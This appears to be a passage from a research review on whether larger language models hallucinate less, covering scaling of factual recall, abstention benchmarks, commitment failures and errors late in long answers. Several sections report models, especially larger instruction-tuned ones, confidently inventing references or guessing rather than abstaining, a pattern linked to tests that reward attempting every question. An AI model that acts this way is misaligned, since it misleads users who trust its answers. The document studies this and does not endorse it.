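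*Beyond Perception* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini on picture puzzles and found more errors in reasoning than in seeing what the pictures contained. Giving the models information about the pictures in advance significantly reduced perception errors but not reasoning errors. These models are now old, and misperceiving a shape may have little in common with misreading a sentence.

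Reasoning can also introduce a misreading. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong only when they wrote out their reasoning. Two of the most prominent causes were over-analysis that led to misinterpretation and applying a rule where it did not belong. In such cases, the model's immediate answer was right, but it abandoned the correct interpretation as it reasoned. These errors don't fit a simple sequence in which the model first interprets the question and then reasons about it.

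Larger models also seem less likely to carry a fault forward. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports experiments that gave models reasoning containing a conflicting, wrong answer. Models with 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer almost every time, a 14-billion-parameter model followed it 30% of the time, and at 32 billion parameters the rate was 1%. The 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, came from a different developer than the other families tested, so size may not explain the whole decline. A planted answer is also easier for a model to reject than its own misunderstanding, because the model can work through the original question and compare answers. Even so, the result counts against the idea that models just pass faults along, and suggests that q in the formula above can grow with size.

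### Why would scaling improve only the steps?

Pre-training rewards a model for interpreting text well. Ackermann and Emanuilov illustrate ambiguity with the sentence "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close." To predict what comes next, it helps to work out whether "it" refers to the candle or the cup. Training adjusts all the layers together, and the model uses the same parameters to interpret and to reason. We would therefore expect scaling to improve both, and the upstream account needs to explain why it would not.

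Scaling may not fix certain failures, for reasons specific to each. An ambiguous question lacks information that no model can recover. An obscure name may appear only two or three times in the training data, and adding parameters does not add examples, although adding data might. Where a myth is more common in print than its correction, a model that predicts text better could be more likely to repeat the myth. None of these is a reason to think that interpretation in general stays fixed as models grow.

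The word "interpretation" is also ambiguous. In a narrow sense, it means working out what the user is asking. A model can understand perfectly that a question is about the 2023 literature prize and still answer "Murakami" because it never learned who won. In this sense, the upstream account fails to explain one of the most common kinds of hallucination. Its supporters can widen the term so that the meaning of "the 2023 laureate" includes the fact that he is Jon Fosse. But then storing more facts improves a model's interpretations, and larger models are supposed to store more facts, so the account's fourth premise is hard to believe.

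The best evidence for unstable meanings comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined. Their average failure score for recognising examples was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. They also failed about 40% of the time when writing or editing examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that did not follow it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme when shown them.

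Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. The poem could also be explained another way. GPT-4o could both state the rule and detect the violation, so it may have had the concept but failed to apply it while writing token by token, which would be a downstream failure.

To measure conflict more directly, they asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether its own text was an instance of that concept. A score of 0 means that the model's judgments always matched what it had been asked to write, and 1 means that they matched no more often than chance.

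| Model | Trained to reason at length | Incoherence score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.03 |

The two DeepSeek models give the most informative comparison, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason. They have the same number of parameters, but incoherence fell from 0.13 in V3 to 0.04 in R1. If this score measures how stable a concept's meaning is, then reasoning improved that stability, contrary to the fourth premise. But a model can evidently become more consistent without using concepts correctly more often across the board. R1 did somewhat better than V3 at recognising examples, about the same at writing them, and worse at editing them, where it failed 52% of the time against V3's 36%.

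### What each account predicts

The capability account predicts that r, q and s in the formula will all approach 1. The strict upstream account predicts that only s will, while r stays roughly fixed and q stays small. A moderate version, in which interpretation improves more slowly than reasoning, predicts something in between. It is more plausible and harder to refute than the strict version.

Only some of the writers are committed to all of the strict account's predictions. For example, even if a user makes a question perfectly clear, the model still lacks the unit for propositions that Mácha wants and the marker that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Their versions therefore give little reason to expect that clarifying a question would help much, whereas the strict account depends on clarification helping. The capability account makes no firm prediction about where in the layers errors arise,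 only that they will become rarer wherever they start. The comparison below assumes that other things stay equal.

| Test | Capability account | Strict upstream account |
|---|---|---|
| Larger size | The wrong-answer share keeps falling towards zero | It falls at first, then levels off once misreadings account for most of the errors |
| Rewording a question | Answers increasingly agree as models grow | Answers go on changing with the wording, even when average accuracy rises |
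| Longer reasoning | The trace catches misreadings as well as faulty steps | The trace repairs faulty steps but defends misreadings |
| Location of errors inside the model | No firm prediction | The representation goes wrong in early layers or in the reading of the question, and later stages pass the fault on |
| Fixing the meaning of a question in advance | It helps weaker models, and helps less as models improve | It removes many errors at any size and makes answers to different wordings agree |

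## Do larger models and more training data produce fewer false answers?

Larger models recall more facts and invent fewer, and the improvement is regular enough to write as a formula. But it varies by topic. The same model may cite real papers on climate change and invent papers on a narrow topic such as preventing school dropout in rural areas. More training data can help if it repeats facts, but can hurt if it adds new ones.

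### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The prompt allowed only a list, so a model that knew too few references would almost have to make some up. Software then searched catalogues of published work for each reference and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Another model judged whether the reference suited the topic. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded the company behind the checking software, so his co-authors ran the comparison of its ratings with those of human reviewers. The ratings matched in 94% of cases, and the software never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

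For 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, steeply in the middle and very slowly near both ends.

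According to the formula, a model has to be about twice as large to score equally well on a topic that is ten times rarer. If a topic is ten times rarer, log₁₀ S drops by 1 and the sum in the brackets drops by 0.46. To offset this, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46 / 1.48, or 0.31, which means multiplying P by about 2. The table applies the formula to four of the topics.

| Topic | Scholarly works | Parameters for a score of 0.5 | Parameters for a score of 0.9 |
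|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 41 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Rural electrification | 9,391 | 190 billion | 5.7 trillion |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 650 billion | 20 trillion |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 1.1 trillion | 33 trillion |

On any topic, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about thirty times as many parameters. Most of these figures are rough because they lie far beyond the largest model in the fit. Smith and colleagues put the last one at about 50 trillion, and the difference may come from rounding in the published coefficients. The largest model of known size they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly what the formula gives, but only 0.43 on rural dropout, where the formula gives 0.56.

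The kind of error also changes with size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced 215 references, of which the software could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models more often named a real paper and got a detail wrong. They also correctly recalled less-cited papers. The typical paper that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

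Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in scores. Size accounts for 42 percentage points and frequency for 18. Within single model families, the share rises to between 74% and 94%, but each family contributed only three to six models, and it is easy to fit a line to so few points.

The formula is a sigmoid that approaches 1 by construction, so it cannot show whether errors would ever stop falling. The largest closed models seemed to level off between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro then reached 0.85. Invented details caused only part of the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 for the authenticity of its references and 0.81 overall, so it lost more points for real papers that did not quite fit the topic than for false details.

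### Why rare facts need more parameters

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition, in which a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for. The representations of different facts overlap, so retrieving one picks up interference from the others. Repeating a fact in the training data strengthens its signal, and a larger model has more room and so less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal exceeds the interference. They offer this explanation as motivation for their formula, not a derivation of it. If it is right, some false answers begin in the model's representations, as in the upstream account, but scaling fixes them.

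Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then hold 14 billion bits, which he estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calculates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if there are some 500 plausible years, since 2⁹ is 512. At that rate, 14 billion bits would hold about 1.5 billion founding years.

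Models of that size get obscure facts wrong because they see those facts too rarely in training. A model stores two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, it stores only about 1 bit per parameter, according to the summary of earlier work in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size, but that it memorised almost none of them accurately in fewer than about 35 passes through the data. Most obscure facts appear far less often than that. A later section discusses a proof that links errors to facts seen only once.

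*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed the importance of repetition. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. They estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Smith and colleagues' doubling for each tenfold drop in frequency looks much gentler, but their test was easier in one respect. A model asked for ten references can give the ones it has learned best, whereas each of Kandpal and colleagues' questions required a particular fact.

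Li's own test also measured recall of particular facts, with about 1,300 questions on topics ranging from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Between September 2023 and June 2026, models of a given size showed no clear improvement on these questions, while their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. A model that never learned the year an obscure museum opened cannot work it out by reasoning.

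Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of Li's analysis and found serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and the scoring code gave small models scores that were too high. Correcting for both cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the method is unreliable for estimating the size of closed models. But the link between size and accuracy remained, and the lack of progress over time held up under every check they tried. Li has since removed many of the ambiguous questions and changed the scoring.

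Some of Li's more detailed results show that facts about the same thing can differ greatly in difficulty. Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely say when it opened, so models know its name much better than its date. Models also tend to guess at dates, and gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about founding and opening years, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. At similar citation counts, they recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as researchers with distinctive names. The models may be merging several people who share a name, which would be a case of unstable meaning. The questions may also be at fault, since Benjamin and Lawrence found that a quarter of the researcher questions could refer to more than one person.

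### Adding facts and repeating them

The effect of more data is hard to measure with ordinary training text, because nobody knows exactly which facts the text contains or how often. So in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a database of facts. Each entry had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date, with special markers identifying each part. Every fact appeared exactly once in each pass through the data. The researchers gave a model a subject and a relation, asked it for the object, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the database didn't list it for that pair.

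For a fixed set of facts, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models that trained for longer and so saw each fact more often. When the set grew from about 6.5 million facts to 65 million, models of the same size made more errors after the same number of passes, because they had ten times as much to memorise. A larger collection of web text usually adds new facts but also repeats old ones in different words. This repetition is probably why more data normally helps, and why it helps least with facts that people seldom write about.

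A model trained on more facts can know more and still have a higher error rate. Suppose one model learns 90% of 1 million facts, and another of the same size learns 30% of 10 million. The second knows 3 million facts and the first knows 900,000. But if users ask each model about all the facts it was trained on, the second will get 70% wrong, compared with 10% for the first.

Models needed 20 or more passes over the training data to get close to their lowest error rates, whereas developers at the time usually made one pass or a few. To get the error rate on facts in the training data down to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the standard recipe for efficient training would suggest. The largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, still got about 5% of answers wrong on facts it had been trained on many times. Always choosing the most probable token reduced this to about 1.5%,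 but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts that were not in the training data, no model's error rate fell below 50%, and too many passes raised it.

These models were tiny by current standards, and a database is not much like ordinary prose. But the markers specified exactly which relation each question was about, and the models still hallucinated. This is direct evidence that a false answer does not have to start with a misread question.

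Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to spot the hallucinations. Larger detectors did better, but the remaining errors of larger models were harder to find. Bender predicted that human readers would be less likely to notice the errors that remained, and something similar seems to hold for software.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

If models gave false answers only because they lacked facts, the best current models should have little trouble with anything in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the answer. To see whether it could recall the fact, they left out the passage and asked four questions, two about where Oasis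 first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it was usually right on all four.

Larger models stored far more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts stored rose from 15% at 1 billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98%. Yet without a reasoning trace, such leading models failed the recall test on roughly 26% to 34% of all the facts. In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity affected recall more than storage. The model had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% from the least visited pages and 85% from the most visited.

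This is better evidence for the upstream account than anything in the scaling formula, because the model fails to retrieve a fact stored in its parameters even when the question is clear. But the failure differs somewhat from the one the account describes. Changing only the wording of a question made no significant difference, whereas reversing its direction did. Reasoning traces also recovered many of the lost facts, which we would not expect if the strict version of the account were true.

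The gap warrants some caution. A passage of about a hundred words provides clues that a bare question lacks, so some of the "stored" facts may be good guesses, even though Calderon and colleagues chose facts meant to be hard to guess. The recall test is also strict. A model that fails one question out of four counts as not knowing the fact, so a failure rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of answers are wrong. Finally, Wikipedia is about as well represented in training data as any source can be, so Smith and colleagues' rural dropout papers are a better guide to obscure material.

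### When the facts are in front of the model

Recall matters less when a model only has to put supplied information into words. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, studied models that turned tables and other structured data into sentences. By inconsistency they mean unfaithfulness to the data. They trained 19 models from three older families further on each of five datasets and found that the unfaithfulness usually followed

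inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D

where x is the number of parameters in billions and β lies between about −1.8 and −0.6. The "exponentially" in the title therefore describes a fall. If β is −1, each additional billion parameters removes 63% of whatever lies above D, and at 4 billion only about 2% of the removable part is left. In practice the curves flattened at around 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The strict upstream account predicts a rapid fall followed by a plateau, and missing knowledge can't easily explain the plateau, because the model's input contains the data. But the largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, so the tests could have missed a slower decline at larger sizes. All the scores came from automatic metrics, with no human check, and if a metric marks down faithful sentences, part of D comes from errors in the metric. On two of the datasets, covering restaurants and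 video games, inconsistency rose with model size when models always chose the most probable token. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that larger models may have overfitted to the narrow subject matter, or that this way of choosing tokens reinforces errors in the training data.

### When larger models repeated more myths

Larger models are usually more truthful. The best-known exception comes from TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that asks about popular misconceptions, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Among the models of the time, larger ones tended to be less truthful because they had better learned what people commonly write, including myths that a smaller model might not know and so couldn't repeat.

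The pattern later turned out to be U-shaped, with truthfulness falling as models grew and then rising again. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for the turning point in 63 models from 16 families, all before post-training. He compared their scores on TruthfulQA with their scores on HellaSwag, which he uses as a measure of reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. For each step up in size within a family, he divided the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. A negative result means one score rose while the other fell.

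The result was negative for small models in most families and positive for large ones, but the size at which it changed sign varied about sixtyfold.

| Family | Parameters at which the sign changes |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.12 billion |
| Cerebras, GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion |
| Pythia | 3.5 billion |
| Falcon | 7 billion |
| Phi, Qwen3 | No negative phase at any size tested |

Phi and Qwen3 were trained on carefully selected data, which suggests that the choice of training data matters as much as model size. Amin acknowledges that other changes in training could also explain the improvement from one Qwen generation to the next. The early decline may have reversed because a model first learns the sentence that people print most often, and needs more capacity to learn the contexts that mark it as a myth. If so, the decline was a stage in learning rather than a lasting effect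 of predicting text well.

Some of the paper's statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across eight Pythia models shows that one score rose steadily as the other fell, but not that truthfulness fell by much. The 95% interval for Pythia's turning point runs from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so that family alone barely establishes that there was a turn. In OLMo, another open family, the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters while HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points. Newer families could also have trained on TruthfulQA's questions, which have been public for years.

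The paper's title is also overstated. A model that repeats a myth from its training data is mistaken, and would be lying only if it believed the myth was false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes the same distinction and criticises developers for presenting tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty.

### What comparisons between families cannot show

In Smith and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61, while Mistral Medium 3.1, which they list at 250 billion, scored 0.56. Llama 3.3, which is newer than Llama 3.1 and also has 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.45. Differences in data and training can therefore outweigh a threefold difference in size. Fitting one trend line to many model families does not remove these differences, and if developers give their larger models better data, the benefit of that data will look like an effect of size.

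Model families like Pythia offer a cleaner comparison because all the models in the family were trained on the same text in the same order, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot make such a comparison among the leading closed models. The evidence that size itself reduces false answers is therefore strongest for models much smaller than the ones most people use.

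The tests also differ in how they treat a model that doesn't know the answer. Smith and colleagues' prompt pressed models to produce ten references whether they knew them or not, and Li scored both wrong answers and "I don't know" as zero. The results show that larger models can give more correct answers, but not how often they would still guess if they were free to abstain.

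## Do larger models know when they do not know?

A model that can abstain can give fewer false answers by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining more often when it can't, and it can improve at one without improving at the other. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions in a test correctly, answers 40% wrongly and abstains on the remaining 40%. If a larger successor answers 60% correctly but never abstains, it still answers 40% wrongly.

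### Who abstains on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience can separate the two abilities because its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. Ordinary users rarely say this, so a model may guess more in everyday use than its score suggests. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. According to Jackson and colleagues, an automated agent writes them from authoritative sources, and the researchers test their difficulty on leading models. The agent also removes ambiguity, for example by changing "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

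When the benchmark launched, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames tests that don't penalise wrong answers, because such tests give developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. The table shows four of the launch models and the most accurate model of December 2026. The last column gives right answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined.

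| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 87% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and also more than twice as many wrong ones. Haiku left about 62% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. If it had abstained at random, answering every question would have given it an accuracy of about 42%, higher than any model in the test achieved. That is implausible for a small model, so Haiku must have abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

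Since then, most of the progress among the most knowledgeable models has come from greater knowledge. On the original questions, the best accuracy rose from 39% at launch to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% in September. It answered about 24% of the questions wrong, less than half of GPT-5's share, but its hallucination rate was still 73%. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have answered about 27% wrong. Better abstention therefore explains only about 3 points of the roughly 25-point gap between the two models' wrong-answer shares.

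Very different models had the lowest hallucination rates in December 2026. Artificial Analysis lists two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at 4% and LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. The share of questions a model answers wrongly cannot exceed its hallucination rate, so LFM3-1.7B got at most 8% wrong, a smaller share than Fable 5.2 did.

LFM3-1.7B can probably answer few of the questions in AA-Omniscience. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had stored only 15% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and AA-Omniscience covers more specialised material. Suppose LFM3-1.7B can answer 5% of the questions correctly. If it attempts 8% of the questions, chosen at random, it will get 0.4% of the total right and 7.6% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 8%. If it instead answers every question it can and guesses wrongly on another 7.6% of the total, its rate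 will also be 8%. The rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that recognises which questions it can answer from one that rarely answers at all.

Gemini 4 is a better example of restraint, although it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it evidently abstains on most questions it can't answer, whereas Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88% on the older questions. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4's net score can be no higher than 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy is at most about 66%.

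Among open-weight models, hallucination rates do not consistently fall as parameter count rises either. At launch, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was among the models with low hallucination rates, while gpt-oss-120b had a high one despite doing well on general intelligence tests. Size alone does not explain this difference. The largest open model in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as LFM3-1.7B, yet it is not among the three models with the lowest rates. Li found that accuracy rises by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, but the few models compared here suggest no similar rule for abstention, which developers can train into a model of any size.

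### From avoiding questions to plausible errors

Earlier evidence suggested that scaling made models guess more often. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models also trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions, but gave plausible but wrong answers much more often. People checking answers to difficult questions frequently missed the errors.

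Both size and training changed between the early and late models, so the trend cannot be attributed to size alone. A model without instruction training can also avoid a question by changing the subject, which does not show that it knows it lacks the answer. Gemini 4's results show that a capable model does not have to behave as those models did. But two studies from 2026 report related problems in newer open models, and both link them to size.

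### When the right answer comes second

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* looks at the first token of a short answer, where the model usually commits itself. The measure adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v | question), over every first token v of an accepted form

In one example the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a total probability of about 50% to tokens that begin some form of this answer ("Saint" 24%, "C" 13%, "St" 12% and a few rarer ones). It gives 31% to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so it chooses "Mos".

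The study calls an error a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2 and the final answer was still wrong. It asked each model 3,000 short factual questions. These are the results for some of the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token itself wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (3%) |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6%) |
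| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6%) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (9%) |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |

Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures, both in number and as a share of errors. The pattern holds at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. However, the largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the small ones, so the Qwen comparison does not isolate size.

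The count probably overstates how often the model had the right answer available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the correct answer but the rest did not. If the answer is "Adam Smith" and the model writes "Adam Levine", the high probability of "Adam" may have come from "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". The last column excludes these cases, which lowers the share to between 3% and 10%.

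Grading may also inflate the count of commitment failures. The study marks an answer wrong if it contains none of the accepted forms. A correct answer in an unlisted form would often begin with the right token and so be counted as a commitment failure. The study gives "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington" as an example of an error, but that answer would normally pass this test because it contains the accepted answer.

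Even in the strict cases, an "available" right answer could be less probable than the wrong one. In the 70-billion and 72-billion-parameter models trained to follow instructions, the right answer was a serious candidate, but the wrong token typically had about one and a half times the probability of all forms of the right answer combined. Even a well-calibrated model will make some errors of this kind, because the less probable answer is sometimes the true one. Spelling variants like "Saint" and "St" explain few of the large models' errors, since choosing the answer with the highest combined probability corrected only about 2% of the strict cases.

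The models' confidence in their wrong choices is stronger evidence about self-knowledge. In the strict cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In most versions without instruction training, it stayed at around 0.3 at every size, so post-training seems to make large models surer of their wrong answers. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, a model should abstain when its confidence is below one half. If the Qwen models used the token's probability as their confidence, the smallest would usually abstain in these cases and the largest would usually answer.

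Instruction training does not seem to be why commitment failures are common. The 70-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions without it had rates of 40% and 42%, close to those of their trained counterparts. The evidence comes almost entirely from answers of one to three tokens. For longer answers, the paper gives conflicting accounts of P_mass when the model was wrong. The main text reports an average of 0.77, but an appendix describes it as near zero.

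### Errors late in a long answer

A model that writes several paragraphs has to decide repeatedly whether it knows enough to continue. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that larger models start long answers with a smaller share of unsupported claims, but that this share rises more, in relative terms, by the end. Models wrote long answers without a reasoning trace. Claude then split each answer into individual claims, searched the web for support, and labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti estimated both quantities from these labels.

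The table gives estimates for the Qwen3 family on 401 open-ended topics. Multiplying the starting share by the rise gives the approximate final share.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | about 42% | 20 |
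| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | about 28% | 17 |

Larger models were more reliable throughout, so "reliability scales inversely" is a misleading description of these results. Even at the end of an answer, the largest model makes far fewer unsupported claims than the smallest. Its relative rise in unsupported claims is about eleven times as large, but dividing by a small starting share makes any increase look large, and a model that starts at 63% has little room to get worse. In percentage points, the increase peaks at 4 billion parameters.

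Another test, on 48 people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about, gives Chakrabarti more support. The share of unsupported claims among the first ones fell from 89% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 45% in the largest, but among the last ones it fell only from about 92% to 85%. However, Claude checked the claims against about ten web pages per subject and marked a claim unsupported if the pages didn't mention it. Some late claims may have been true but too obscure to appear on those pages.

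Writers also tend to begin with what they know best. A model writing a biography might start with the person's profession and end with the name of their school, which is harder to get right regardless of what the model wrote before it. So a decline in accuracy over the course of an answer does not prove that earlier errors cause later ones.

To look for snowballing, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. The analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to exclude topics the model knew nothing about. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the next claim was unsupported 80% of the time after an unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, even though the larger model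 made fewer errors in both situations. Some of this clustering could occur without snowballing, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail.

Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing. A larger model from the same family ran alongside and scored each token x that the smaller one was considering. Their disagreement about the token is

δ(x) = log p_small(x) − log p_large(x)

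A high δ means that the smaller model gives the token a much higher probability than the larger model does. Chakrabarti separates the average of δ from its variance, and calls the variance "risk". When the smaller model gave the larger model's most likely token far too low a probability compared with the larger model, the procedure adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. In the most successful settings, the target was to halve the variance while keeping the average the same. The smaller model then continued generating text.

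In six models, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 35% to 13%. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the text.

But there were only about 20 answers for each of the Qwen and OLMo models, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also depends on a larger model to evaluate every candidate token. Some of the benefit may come from that model's greater knowledge, although Chakrabarti tried to rule this out by fixing the average. Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, not as a usable product.

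A second experiment adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This is weaker evidence because the experiment included only answers whose second claim was unsupported, so regenerating the passage would have removed some of those errors by chance. After an error, Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported only half the time, so regenerating might remove about half of its second errors, more than the 33% to 39% that the intervention removed.

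In the Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim, but the increase shrank by half within one token. The disagreement with the larger model took about three to five tokens to shrink by half. A model that used its own uncertainty to decide when to stop would therefore have only a brief warning.

### Citations, searches and obscure facts

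Models have more chances to make errors in long conversations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. It has 950 opening questions, each followed by two more from another model playing the user. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge finds the source, reads the full text if possible, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

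This standard differs from AA-Omniscience's. A true claim with the wrong citation fails, and a model is neither rewarded nor penalized for making no claim on a point. In programming, the whole response fails if it includes an error such as a function that does not exist. The table shows the percentage of claims (or responses, for programming) that failed for two leading models of late 2025.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | With web search |
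|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

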